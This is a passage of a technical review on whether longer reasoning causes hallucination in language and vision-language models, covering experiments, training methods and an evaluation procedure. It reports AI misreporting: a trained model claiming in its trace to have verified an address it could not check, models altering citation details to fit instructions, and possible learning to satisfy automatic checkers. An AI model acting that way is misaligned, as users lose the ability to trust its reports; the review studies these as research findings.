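Changing a model's access to the image is a better test of cause than measuring its attention. Sammani and Deligiannis deleted all the image tokens from the model's memory after it had written a certain number of tokens, then let it continue. The table shows accuracy for two of their eight models on HallusionBench and on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning about images:

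| Test | Model | Image kept | Deleted after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista | Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9% | 34.4% | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.6% | 27.9% | 35.5% | 46.0% |
| HallusionBench | Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.7% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.6% |

Deleting the image after 200 tokens lowered scores by less than two points in 31 of 32 combinations of model and test. But many responses had already ended by then, which weakens this result. On HallusionBench, for example, Qwen3-VL-4B's responses averaged only 109 tokens.

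Deleting the image after 50 tokens is more informative. It affected about half or more of the HallusionBench responses in every model, yet none of the eight models lost as much as two points. On LogicVista, the same deletion lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by almost 24 points. The image evidently remains necessary for much longer on some tasks than on others.

The HallusionBench result is not enough to determine whether declining attention to the image causes errors. If a model makes mistakes because it has already stopped using the image, deleting the image will change nothing. The experiment shows that the remaining attention to the image after 50 tokens contributed little to accuracy on this test, but more attention might have helped.

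A model can also keep visual information without attending to the image. Its internal representations of earlier words may contain information it extracted from the image when it wrote them, and these representations remain after the image tokens are gone. Low attention to the image late in a trace may therefore mean only that the model has already extracted the relevant information.

In another experiment, Sammani and Deligiannis removed the image from roughly the last 15 of Qwen3-VL-4B's 36 layers before the model began to write. Its average response on HallusionBench grew from 109 to 268 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 74.6% to 68.0%. If a picture that is hard to make out has the same effect, longer traces will contain more errors even if their length doesn't cause them.

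### Restoring attention to the image

If declining attention to the image causes errors, restoring it should reduce them. Yang and colleagues try to restore it by averaging neighbouring text entries in the model's memory, so that fewer of them share attention with the image. If every ten entries became one, the 1,100 text tokens in the earlier example would become 110 entries, and with equal weights the image's share of attention would rise from 34% to 84%. Their method, IKOD, combines predictions from this compressed memory with the model's ordinary predictions.

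They report that all eight models hallucinated less and mentioned no fewer real objects. This is some evidence that competition from text contributes to errors in image descriptions. However, averaging the text also blurs its content, which could weaken the language prior directly. The result also comes from descriptions and short answers, so it may not hold for long reasoning.

Another approach is to supply the image again. If all tokens received equal weight, a second copy of the image would raise its share of attention in the same example from 34% to 51%. Take-along Visual Conditioning brings the image back during long reasoning, and *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* reports some improvement from reinserting it at intervals. But a model given the image again may also reason more, or differently, so a gain alone doesn't show that the image was responsible.

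Peng, Lv and Hu (2026), in *ReGround*, include controls for some of these differences. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decide, after a first attempt at a question, whether to check the picture again. If so, the model writes a short note about what to check, receives the image a second time and answers again. The training used about 68,000 examples, followed by reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues compared this with versions that reasoned in one round or had a second round without the image:

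| Version | MathVista | MathVision | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.2 | 27.0 | 64.7 |
| Fine-tuned to reason in one round | 68.8 | 27.4 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned, second round without the image | 69.1 | 27.6 | 66.8 |
| Fine-tuned, second round with the image | 70.6 | 28.7 | 69.7 |
| With reinforcement learning, second round without the image | 69.9 | 28.2 | 68.3 |
| With reinforcement learning, second round with the image | 72.0 | 29.8 | 71.5 |

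After reinforcement learning, the second copy of the image added about three points on HallusionBench and about two on each of the mathematics tests. The version without it still gained 3.6 of the 6.8 points on HallusionBench, so much of the improvement came from the training or the second round of text.

Supplying the image again did not reliably help unless the model also had notes on what to check. When the researchers replaced its notes with "Please look at the image again carefully", it scored 2.1 points lower than the original model on HallusionBench and 0.8 points lower on MathVista, but less than a point higher on MathVerse and MathVision. With its own notes, it scored 2.8 to 6.8 points higher on all four. The image was supplied again in both cases, so dilution can't explain the difference.

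In one example, the model had to subtract any tiny yellow cylinders and small blue spheres from a scene and count the remaining objects. It correctly answered nine. When it was given the image again with the general instruction, it reasoned that a cyan cylinder might be yellow and changed its answer to eight. With its note to check the sphere's material and look for yellow objects, it kept the right answer. Looking at the image again can therefore cause a perceptual hallucination as well as correct one.

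Peng and colleagues also measured how widely attention was spread over the image. In 98% of 2,510 cases it narrowed during the first attempt, and in 94% it widened again when the image returned. They treat this as an indirect sign that the model's reasoning becomes less grounded in the image and then recovers. But narrower attention can also mean better focus. Li, Liu and colleagues found that attention was more widely spread for hallucinated words than for real ones, which suggests the spread of attention isn't a reliable measure of how well a model uses an image.

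ReGround did not hold output length fixed. Across MathVista, MathVision and HallusionBench, average output grew from 269 to 476 tokens, while accuracy rose from 61.2% to 66.1%. Longer output evidently doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least when the model has learned to return to the image for a specific reason. The second round without the image is a rough control for the extra text, but the paper doesn't compare the lengths of the two versions.

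A cleaner experiment would leave the model's trace unchanged and insert either a second copy of the image or the same number of tokens from an unrelated image. The model would then answer without further reasoning. Because the trace and the total length would be the same in both cases, any difference in accuracy would come from renewed access to the right image. Repeating this with traces of 200 and 2,000 tokens would show whether the second copy helps more with a longer trace, as it should if declining attention explains the errors.

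## Testing whether training or the content of the reasoning is the cause

Two other explanations for the errors don't depend on length. One is that training a model to reason changes its parameters, which may damage its recall or make it more likely to guess. The other is the content of the reasoning. A single false sentence in a long trace may lead to a wrong answer, while the rest of the text does no harm.

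If training is the cause, models that write traces of similar length should hallucinate at different rates depending on how developers trained them. If the content of the reasoning is the cause, changing a claim in a trace should change the answer even when the length stays the same. If only length matters, neither the training method nor the changed claim should make much difference.

### How the training routes compare

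Yao and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of 17,944 quiz questions. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy for each training route, in percentage points:

| Training route | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
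| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

They conclude that the full route tends to reduce hallucination and the two shorter routes tend to increase it. But they measured accuracy without counting abstentions, so a model that lost accuracy may have declined more questions rather than given more wrong answers.

The first row is also weaker evidence about training than it appears. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers compared the same model with reasoning on and off, so training can't explain the difference. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4-Z1-9B with chat models rather than the models these two started from. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B was compared with the model it started from. It gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA. The SimpleQA gain could be chance, but the TriviaQA gain probably isn't.

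The losses in the second row are too large to dismiss. DeepMath-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, fell from 54.5% to 34.4% on TriviaQA. Some of its traces were repetitive. When asked for a line from a television series, it repeated an invented quotation until it ran out of space, without giving an answer. Yao and colleagues found this flaw, which they call repetition, in 14.7% of the model's wrong answers on TriviaQA. In another 4.3%, the final answer didn't match the reasoning. The model got 65.6% of the questions wrong, so even if it would otherwise have answered all the affected questions correctly, the two faults would account for only 12.5 points of its 20-point loss.

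Training could cause both the length and the error in flaw repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop, writes a very long trace and then fails. Length would then correlate strongly with errors. A token limit would shorten the loop, but the model would still lack the fact it needed.

Training may also affect how well a model judges what it knows. Yao and colleagues asked models each question ten times and measured confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as the expected calibration error, rose from 0.114 to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B, which had fine-tuning only. It fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-4-Z1-32B. A poorly calibrated model may answer when it should decline, whatever the length of its trace.

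In the clearest comparison, the model whose parameters changed more did better, which is evidence against the idea that training simply overwrites stored facts. The average parameter change in GLM-4-Z1-32B was almost 300 times as large as in DeepMath-Zero, yet the GLM model's accuracy improved. The comparison is rough because the two models have different parameter scales. Yao and colleagues also studied finished models from several companies, whose training data and settings differ, and they acknowledge that they would need to train models themselves for a stricter test.

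Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning is not a general rule for avoiding hallucination, because the results for images are the opposite of those for facts. Among the larger models that Liu and colleagues tested, the two that were fine-tuned first were less accurate than the four trained with reinforcement learning alone. The starting models may explain the disagreement. The factual models in the second row began as raw text predictors, so fine-tuning might have taught them to finish a trace and answer the question. Qwen2.5-VL could already follow instructions, so it had less to gain from fine-tuning.

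### Rewarding only the final answer

Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, blame the usual practice in reinforcement learning of rewarding the final answer but not the steps before it. Their paper, first released as *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compares six reasoning models with ordinary ones on three tests. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, DeepSeek-R1 gave 45.2% truthful answers, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3. On HaluEval, where the model chooses the correct one of two answers, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 scored 70.6%.

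Yao and colleagues' study compared the same two models, and R1 did better than V3. The studies' results probably differ because they used different tests. SimpleQA and TriviaQA test whether a model can recall a fact, whereas HaluEval tests whether it can reject a plausible falsehood. Reasoning could help with recall while making it easier for a model to rationalize the wrong option.

Some of the other HaluEval scores probably don't measure hallucination. A model that guessed would get about 50% right, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 11.6%. It may have failed to finish or to give its choice in the required form. The results also include a counterexample, since OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests.

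Li and Ng offer a theoretical account of how rewarding only the final answer could cause hallucination. Suppose that the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that the model is right with probability $p$. Its average learning signal is proportional to $p$, and the variance of that signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$. The noise relative to the signal is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

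which is 1 when $p$ is 50% and about 10 when $p$ is 1%. (Li and Ng describe the variance as extremely high for small $p$, but it actually shrinks, and only the ratio grows.) On hard questions, training is therefore unstable. They add that the model has to keep trying varied answers to find one that earns a reward, and that this randomness makes false statements more likely. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer always receives a reward of zero, so nothing in the training pushes it towards another answer.

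The last point is sound, but it explains why an error might survive training, not why training would add new ones. The need for variety is plausible, though Li and Ng assume it rather than derive it. The account also doesn't directly cover four of the six reasoning models in their comparison, which were fine-tuned on R1's traces without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could have harmed those models only through the traces they copied.

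Their own training method provides better evidence. It splits each trace into sentences and checks them against Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The method adds the average score to the reward for the final answer. If a false sentence appears in an otherwise successful attempt, training makes that sentence less likely and the rest more likely.

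Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for true reasoning steps, using about 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, and it improved greatly at mathematics. They also trained a second version on the same questions, rewarding only the final answer. The two versions wrote responses of similar length, but the one rewarded for true steps had a much higher factuality score and did better on HaluEval.

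Changing the reward changed the hallucination rate but left the length about the same, which is direct evidence that length doesn't determine the rate. This result doesn't establish that rewarding final answers caused the errors in R1 or QwQ, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) points out that methods of this kind mostly rely on outside knowledge to detect errors and reveal little about how errors arise during reasoning.

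A similar attempt had smaller and less consistent effects. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewarded models for each fact in the trace that Wikipedia supported, up to 15, when the final answer was wrong. After initial fine-tuning followed by this training, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted rose from 1.9% to 4.6%, but ordinary fine-tuning alone reached 4.1%. Skywork-OR1-7B's accuracy fell from 5.2% to 4.6%. The reward had no penalty for false facts, so a model could earn more by stating true and false ones together. The effect of a factual reward apparently depends a good deal on its details.

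### A model trained to reason about facts

The strongest evidence that training is the cause comes from a model that hallucinated less after learning to write reasoning traces. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes no separate trace. They fine-tuned it on its own most accurate reasoning attempts for 3,000 questions, then applied reinforcement learning with another 4,000.

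Their task was to write long answers, such as biographies and explanations, so the researchers couldn't check for one correct reply. An automatic system instead extracted the claims from each answer and looked for support through web search. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the reward was

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

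The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance. All three are needed because a model can be precise by making one safe claim, and both precise and detailed by reciting facts about something else. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many true facts about immigration law.

The researchers tested several weightings on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often a judge, GPT-4o, preferred the new model's answer to the original model's.

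| Version | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Rewarded for precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

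The paper's main model was rewarded for precision and relevance, but not explicitly for detail. Its share of unsupported claims fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. The number of unsupported claims halved while the number of supported ones rose by almost a quarter, so the model didn't become more accurate just by writing less. The version with a small reward for detail did nearly as well.

Trace length grew from zero to what seems to be a few hundred words. Chen and colleagues plot the lengths without stating an average, but the full trace they print, for a question about Bellevue Hospital, has about 360 words. Both the traces and the answers got much longer early in reinforcement learning and then levelled off. Over the whole stage, precision rose from 55.9% to 68.1% and supported claims from 17.5 to 29.0.

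In the hospital example, the original model named a founder, gave an exact founding date and listed the philosopher Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The new model named no founder and left Quine out. In its trace, it mentioned checking the address and wrote that it had already verified the address, although it had no means of checking anything. The conference summary of *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes training as teaching the model to refrain from unsupported claims. That explanation fits this example better than a real check of the facts does.

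So a model can learn to write longer traces and make fewer errors, which means a reasoning trace doesn't necessarily increase hallucination. The study is much weaker evidence that the traces themselves reduced it, because it doesn't report a version trained with the same reward to answer directly. Such a version might have learned to leave out doubtful details just as well. The traces were also only a few hundred words long, so the results don't show what would happen at several thousand.

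The measurements have limits too. Chen and colleagues used related automatic checkers for training and evaluation, though with different underlying models, and did not have people check the results. The model might partly have learned to write claims that such checkers accept. However, the same measurements did show the usual lower precision in existing reasoning models. R1's precision was 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for V3, and QwQ-32B's was 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. These models learned mainly from mathematics and code, which Chen and colleagues suspect reduced their factual accuracy.

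### False statements inside a trace

Training affects errors partly through what it teaches a model to write. If the content of the reasoning matters, some kinds of reasoning should lead to more hallucination than others. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, using R1-Onevision-7B, a reasoning model that accepts images. They divided its traces into segments and labelled each as normal or "divergent", meaning the model was following associations rather than describing the picture. GPT-5 proposed the labels and three annotators checked them. The hallucination rate was about five times as high in the divergent segments as in the normal ones.

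The factor of five comes from one model, and the errors may have influenced the labels. A remark about a dog looks more associative when there is no dog in the picture. If the annotators noticed invented objects while judging the segments, the labelling would account for some of the difference. Having people label the text without seeing the image would reduce this problem.

Ma and colleagues then tried to prevent the errors as they arose. They calculated a score they call visual entropy, which is high when no particular part of the image supports the next word. When the score passed a threshold, they made high-scoring words less likely. In GRIT-3B, another reasoning model, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 23.8% to 16.0%. This suggests word choice at certain points affects hallucination. However, the method directly discourages poorly supported words, so it might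 work whether or not divergent thinking is a distinct cause.

False statements in the trace also tend to reappear in the answer. In R1-Onevision, the hallucination rates of the trace and the answer correlated above 0.96. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated traces that contained invented objects from those that didn't. Clean traces almost always led to clean answers, and traces with hallucinations usually led to answers with hallucinations, though a fair number led to clean answers.

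The comparison doesn't establish causation, although Fang and colleagues treat the relationship as causal. A cluttered or blurry picture could cause errors in both the trace and the answer. When the task is to describe an image, the answer largely repeats the trace, so the two should agree. Gekhman and colleagues' audit of invented facts had the same weakness, although they reduced it by comparing traces for the same question. Zhang's experiment on spatial questions is stronger evidence, because editing the first claim in a trace changed the answers.

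*Seeing Through the Chain* also gives some evidence that length is a cause. The researchers removed the least informative 10% of tokens, mostly connecting words, from a model's traces and fine-tuned the model on the shortened traces with the original answers. They report a notable fall in hallucination, even though the training added no new facts. When they varied the amount removed, 10% worked best, and removing some tokens generally worked better than removing none. The claims in the traces stayed much the same, so the removed words may have done some harm by themselves. But fine-tuning can change a model in other ways, and a 10% cut is too small to show much about traces that are ten times as long.

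They then trained models to prefer traces in which a stronger model had corrected the false statements. After both stages, the share of Orsta-R1's descriptions with an invented object fell from 40.7% to 35.3%, or about 16 fewer descriptions out of 300. R1-Onevision had only about five fewer. Orsta-R1 also wrote longer and more detailed answers after training, with a lower share of hallucinated sentences, so the improvement didn't come from saying less.

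### Changing the facts to fit the instructions

Reasoning can also introduce errors when a model tries to satisfy a request it can't meet from memory. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to list ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. He chose topics where most well-known work appeared at conferences or as preprints. The models had no search tool, had to fill in every field and could not add an explanation, so they had no good way to indicate that they couldn't recall enough journal articles.

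With little or no reasoning, the models mostly ignored the restriction. Conference papers and preprints made up 74.8% of GPT-5.2's references and 66.0% of Gemini's. With reasoning, these shares fell to 13.2% and 26.0%. But in 11% to 13% of cases, the models now altered a real paper's details to make it look like a journal article, for example by attributing a NeurIPS conference paper to an IEEE journal. Another 11% to 12% of the references were entirely made up.

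A false journal name is more harmful than a correctly labelled conference paper, because a reader can see at once that the conference paper breaks the rule. Still, Niimi's conclusion that reasoning merely replaces one fault with another is too pessimistic about GPT-5.2. Even at the top of those ranges, about 62% of its references had none of the three faults with reasoning, compared with at most 25% without it. Some of these references may still have had smaller mistakes, such as wrong page numbers.

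Niimi also scored each reference from 0 for an invented paper to 2 for a real one with accurate details, whether or not it came from a journal. With reasoning, the average rose slightly for GPT-5.2, from 1.48 to 1.56, but fell for Gemini, from 1.57 to 1.37, even though both models followed the instruction better.

The content of the reasoning explains these errors more easily than its length does. A short thought such as "this needs to be a journal" is enough to turn a true reference into a false one. But the experiment compares reasoning settings without varying the goal independently. Asking the same models for any kind of paper, at the same settings, would show whether the distortions disappear without that restriction. Letting the models leave a field empty would show how many of the distortions occur because they have no honest alternative.

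### Testing the explanations against each other

Length alone does not explain these results. Li and Ng's two models wrote about the same amount but differed in factuality, and Zhang's edits changed the answers while barely changing the length. Adding filler also did little harm to most models on spatial questions and, up to a point, improved factual recall.

Differences in training can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-5 mini gave more wrong answers at high effort than at low effort with the same parameters. Training could still have led it to use the extra tokens badly or to abstain less often, but the errors would then depend on what it does at each setting.

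The direct evidence is strongest for the content of the reasoning as the cause, though content may not explain every result. Emptying the reasoning traces of Liu and colleagues' image models didn't close the gap with ordinary models, so training probably had some direct effect too, unless the unfamiliar format caused the remaining gap.

An experiment could separate the effects of training, content and length by exchanging traces. The versions of a model from before and after reasoning training would each write short and long traces for the same questions, and both would then answer from every trace. If training directly damaged recall or perception, the trained version should answer worse even from the earlier version's traces. If content is responsible, one version's traces should mislead both versions. If length is responsible, both should do worse with long traces, regardless of which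 version wrote them or how accurate they are. Both versions would first need some practice with each other's style, since an unfamiliar trace could itself cause errors.

### Length as the number of chances for a bad step

If content carries the effect, length can still matter because a longer trace contains more steps that might be false. Ren and colleagues describe each step as a potential point of failure from which a small mistake can grow. Suppose that every step has the same independent risk $r$ of introducing an error, and that one error ruins the answer. After $n$ steps, the chance of a wrong answer is

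$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If each step has an independent 1% risk of error, the chance of at least one error is about 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100. A model with a constant error rate per step would therefore look much less reliable in long traces, only because they give it more chances to make an error.

This calculation leaves out correction. Suppose that each step also has a 10% chance of repairing an existing error. If $P_0$ is the chance that the model is wrong before it starts reasoning and $c$ is the chance of repair, the chance that it is wrong after $n$ steps is

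$$P_n = \frac{r}{r+c} + \left(P_0 - \frac{r}{r+c}\right)(1-r-c)^n$$

The table uses $r$ = 1% and $c$ = 10%:

| Steps | No correction, starts right | Correction, starts right | Correction, starts wrong 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 6% | 19% |
| 100 | 63% | 9% | 9% |

With correction, the error rate levels off at about 9% instead of approaching 100%. Longer reasoning can therefore hurt a model that would usually answer correctly at once, but it helps one whose first guess is often wrong. Correction may become less likely as a trace gets longer, however. The models that kept developing a false premise about an image, or dismissed the right date when they recalled it, had become harder to correct.

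Steps also differ in their risk of hallucination. If a normal step has a 1% risk and a divergent step has a 5% risk, in line with the ratio Ma and colleagues found, ten divergent steps carry about the same total risk as fifty normal ones (40%). A long trace that describes only what is in the picture can therefore be less risky than a short one that includes speculation.

Risk also varies between questions. Suppose a model has a 10% risk of error per step on one question in ten, because it never learned the relevant facts, and no risk on the others. The average risk is still 1% per step, but after 100 steps only about 10% of the traces contain an error, compared with 63% if every question carried the average risk. On the questions the model never learned the facts for, stopping after ten steps would still leave a 65% chance of an error, so declining to answer would be safer than shortening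 the trace.

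## Choosing a reasoning length for a task and checking the choice

No single reasoning length suits every use of a model, because the risk of error varies so much between questions. Someone deploying a model can choose a starting length based on the published evidence for their kind of question, then test that length on their own questions.

| Kind of question | Where to start | Strength of the evidence |
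|---|---|---|
| A fact the model probably knows | Reasoning on, at low or medium effort | Strong for turning reasoning on, weaker for stopping there |
| A fact it probably lacks | Short reasoning with permission to decline, or search | Fairly strong |
| A question with search or documents | Higher effort | Moderate with search, weak with a fixed set of documents |
| A question answered by looking | A direct answer or a short trace, and a detailed image | Moderate for small open models, weak for the strongest ones |
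| A question that needs looking and then calculation | Reasoning on, with room to finish | Fairly strong that reasoning helps, weak on how much |

Asking the model each question about ten times at low effort can help separate the first two kinds. If the answers agree, the model has probably stored something relevant, and if they vary, it is probably guessing. A model can also repeat a common misconception every time, so it helps to compare some of the answers with a reliable source.

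A little reasoning usually provides most of the benefit for facts the model has learned, though some strong models kept improving at higher reasoning effort. Longer reasoning about facts it hasn't learned may only add guesses, unless the model can search, as GPT-5 mini could in one experiment in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*.

### Looking and calculating

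Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, compared two ways of using more computation on a picture, which were adding image tokens and adding reasoning. They tested two open models with few image tokens (at most 256) or many (usually over 1,000), and with or without reasoning. Their benchmarks included V\*, which has questions about small objects in large photographs; BEAF, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, often after someone has edited it out; and MathVerse, which has geometry problems with diagrams.

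| Test | Model | Few image tokens, no reasoning | Many image tokens | Reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.2% | 82.7% | 58.1% | 82.7% |
| | InternVL3.5-8B | 52.9% | 69.6% | 48.7% | 51.8% |
| BEAF | Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.1% | 86.5% | 79.7% | 81.6% |
| | InternVL3.5-8B | 75.4% | 78.1% | 76.3% | 79.0% |
| MathVerse | Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.1% | 56.2% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| | InternVL3.5-8B | 58.0% | 61.7% | 66.5% | 60.6% |

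On V\*, a more detailed image helped a great deal and reasoning didn't help at all. Reasoning was what helped on MathVerse, where the more detailed image made no difference. The reasoning condition took a vote over five traces, so some of the MathVerse gain may come from voting. On BEAF, reasoning made Qwen worse, mostly because its traces described removed objects as still present. In one case, it inferred a horse from a mounted police officer.

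Some questions that look purely visual should be treated like calculations when choosing a reasoning length. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, gave four models simple tasks such as naming the colour of a marked shape or saying which side has more dots. Without reasoning, the models averaged between 87% and 91%. They averaged only 58.6% on a task that combines several such judgements, saying which side of a scene had more partly hidden red circles, where guessing would score 50%. Reasoning raised this average to 75.5%, although one of the four models got slightly worse.

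Average accuracy over mixed visual tasks is a poor guide to whether reasoning will help on a particular task. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), turning reasoning on in 12 open models raised overall accuracy by 0.9 points, with gains on some tasks and losses on others.

### Testing on one's own questions

A reasonable test has four steps:

1. Collect several hundred questions or more with known answers, in roughly the mix that users will ask, and label each with its kind.
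2. Keep the model version, the prompt and the length of the final answer the same throughout. Allow "I don't know", and tell the model what a wrong answer costs.
3. Run every question at three or more reasoning settings, with several samples at each.
4. For each sample, record the number of reasoning tokens, whether the trace reached the limit, and whether the model was right, wrong or declined.

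Two settings aren't enough because errors can fall and then rise, as they did for GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA.

Repeated samples show how much the answers change by chance. If two runs at the same setting disagree on 40 questions, a similar number of disagreements between two different settings is little evidence that length changed the answers. But sampling each of 1,000 questions five times doesn't give 5,000 independent results. A simple solution is to use the first sample of each question for the main comparison and the others to estimate this chance variation.

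Evaluations should report truncated traces separately because they can reverse the conclusion about reasoning length. Xu and colleagues trained a small detector that checks every 256 tokens whether a model is ready to answer and, if so, stops the reasoning. On MMStar, a mixed test of image questions, average reasoning length fell from 1,650 to 345 tokens, and accuracy rose from 61.7% to 64.8%. This gain alone does not show that the later reasoning was harmful.

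Without the detector, 749 of the 6,000 traces did not finish within the 6,144-token limit. Across the four models, early stopping gained 337 right answers on these questions and lost 149 on the other 5,251, where the model did finish, a drop of almost three points. The overall rise in accuracy therefore isn't evidence that completed long traces are worse, though the detector still saves a lot of computation and gets answers from traces that would otherwise produce none.

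Leaving out truncated traces would also be a mistake, because hard questions are more likely to hit the limit and dropping them would make the longer setting look better than it is. It is better to report results for all questions, and separately for those that finished at both settings.

### A paired comparison of 1,000 questions

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions with short and with long reasoning, and gets these invented results:

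| | Right with long reasoning | Declined with long reasoning | Wrong with long reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right with short reasoning | 580 | 10 | 10 | 600 |
| Declined with short reasoning | 45 | 195 | 40 | 280 |
| Wrong with short reasoning | 12 | 8 | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 637 | 213 | 150 | 1,000 |

With longer reasoning, 50 answers that had been right or declined became wrong, while 20 wrong answers became right or declined, so errors rose from 120 to 150.

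McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain this. It ignores the questions whose status stayed the same and looks only at the 70 that changed. If length made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, so one would expect about 35 in each direction. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(50-20)^2}{50+20} = \frac{900}{70} \approx 12.9$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 12.9 or more about 0.03% of the time. The 3-point increase in errors (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 4.6) is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

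Pairing the questions makes the test much more sensitive. If the two runs, with 120 and 150 errors, were treated as separate sets of questions, the result would be right at the 5% threshold. Sample size also matters. With 100 questions and the same proportions, five answers would get worse and two would get better, giving a statistic of 1.3, which is too small to show that the runs differ.

Comparing three settings takes three pairwise tests, so each test needs a stricter significance threshold, such as 1.7%, to keep the overall risk of a false positive near 5%. Picking the best of several settings also tends to exaggerate its advantage. Choosing the setting on half of the questions and measuring its advantage on the other half avoids this.

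### What the 50 new errors were before

The remedy depends on how the model responded to those 50 questions with short reasoning. In the table, it declined 40 and answered 10 correctly. Because the model gave many more correct answers than abstentions overall, rates are more informative than counts. With longer reasoning, 14% of the abstentions became errors, compared with less than 2% of the correct answers. The main problem is that longer reasoning makes the model answer questions it should decline. A stricter rule about when to decline would address that directly, and a search tool might supply the missing facts.

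If the split were reversed, with 40 right answers and 10 abstentions becoming errors, longer reasoning would mostly be causing errors on questions the model could answer correctly with less reasoning. Letting the model abstain would then help less than using a shorter trace or taking a vote among several short traces.

McNemar's test also leaves out part of the benefit of longer reasoning because it doesn't distinguish right answers from abstentions. Longer reasoning gave 37 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, long reasoning scores 637 − 150 = 487 and short reasoning scores 600 − 120 = 480. If a wrong answer loses three points, long reasoning scores 187 and short reasoning scores 240. A statistically clear rise in hallucination can therefore be worth accepting where errors do little harm. Evaluators should set the penalty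 for a wrong answer before they see the results.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on length | How long the model can continue | Unfinished reasoning | Loops, and right answers that later turn wrong |
| Adaptive routing | Which questions get long reasoning | A router to build and check | A mix of easy and hard questions |
| Option to abstain | How often the model answers | Some right answers lost | Abstentions that turn into errors |
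| Search | What information the model has | Time, fees and unreliable pages | Facts the model lacks |
| Choosing among sampled traces | Which attempt the user sees | Several times the tokens | Answers that vary between samples |
| Re-supplying the image | The visual input late in the trace | More input and another round of text | A specific detail the model can recheck |

A cap on reasoning length is the easiest of these to apply, but a hard cap can cut off useful reasoning. A lower effort setting is probably safer because the model can usually still finish.

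An option to abstain is nearly as easy to add. In the invented example, a rule that restored all 40 lost abstentions would cut errors from 150 to 110, although the model would probably also decline some of the 45 questions it had newly got right. For image questions, a developer with access to token probabilities can also have the system withhold its least certain answers. Raghu and Pandev found that wrong answers had higher average entropy over the whole response than correct ones in all nine combinations of model and test. Adding a check on visual attention lowered the error rate among attempted answers by at most 1.9 percentage points when the system answered 90% of questions, and it raised the error rate on some tests.

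Voting among several short traces takes more compute, but it reduced hallucination in GPT-5 mini. Results from Fang and colleagues suggest that selecting traces free of false statements can also help, but a second model or a web search has to check each trace first.

Peng and colleagues showed that giving the model the image again works best when the model has noted what to recheck. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) points out that this may do little if the model couldn't make out the detail in the first place. In that case, the results on V\* suggest that a more detailed version of the image is more promising.

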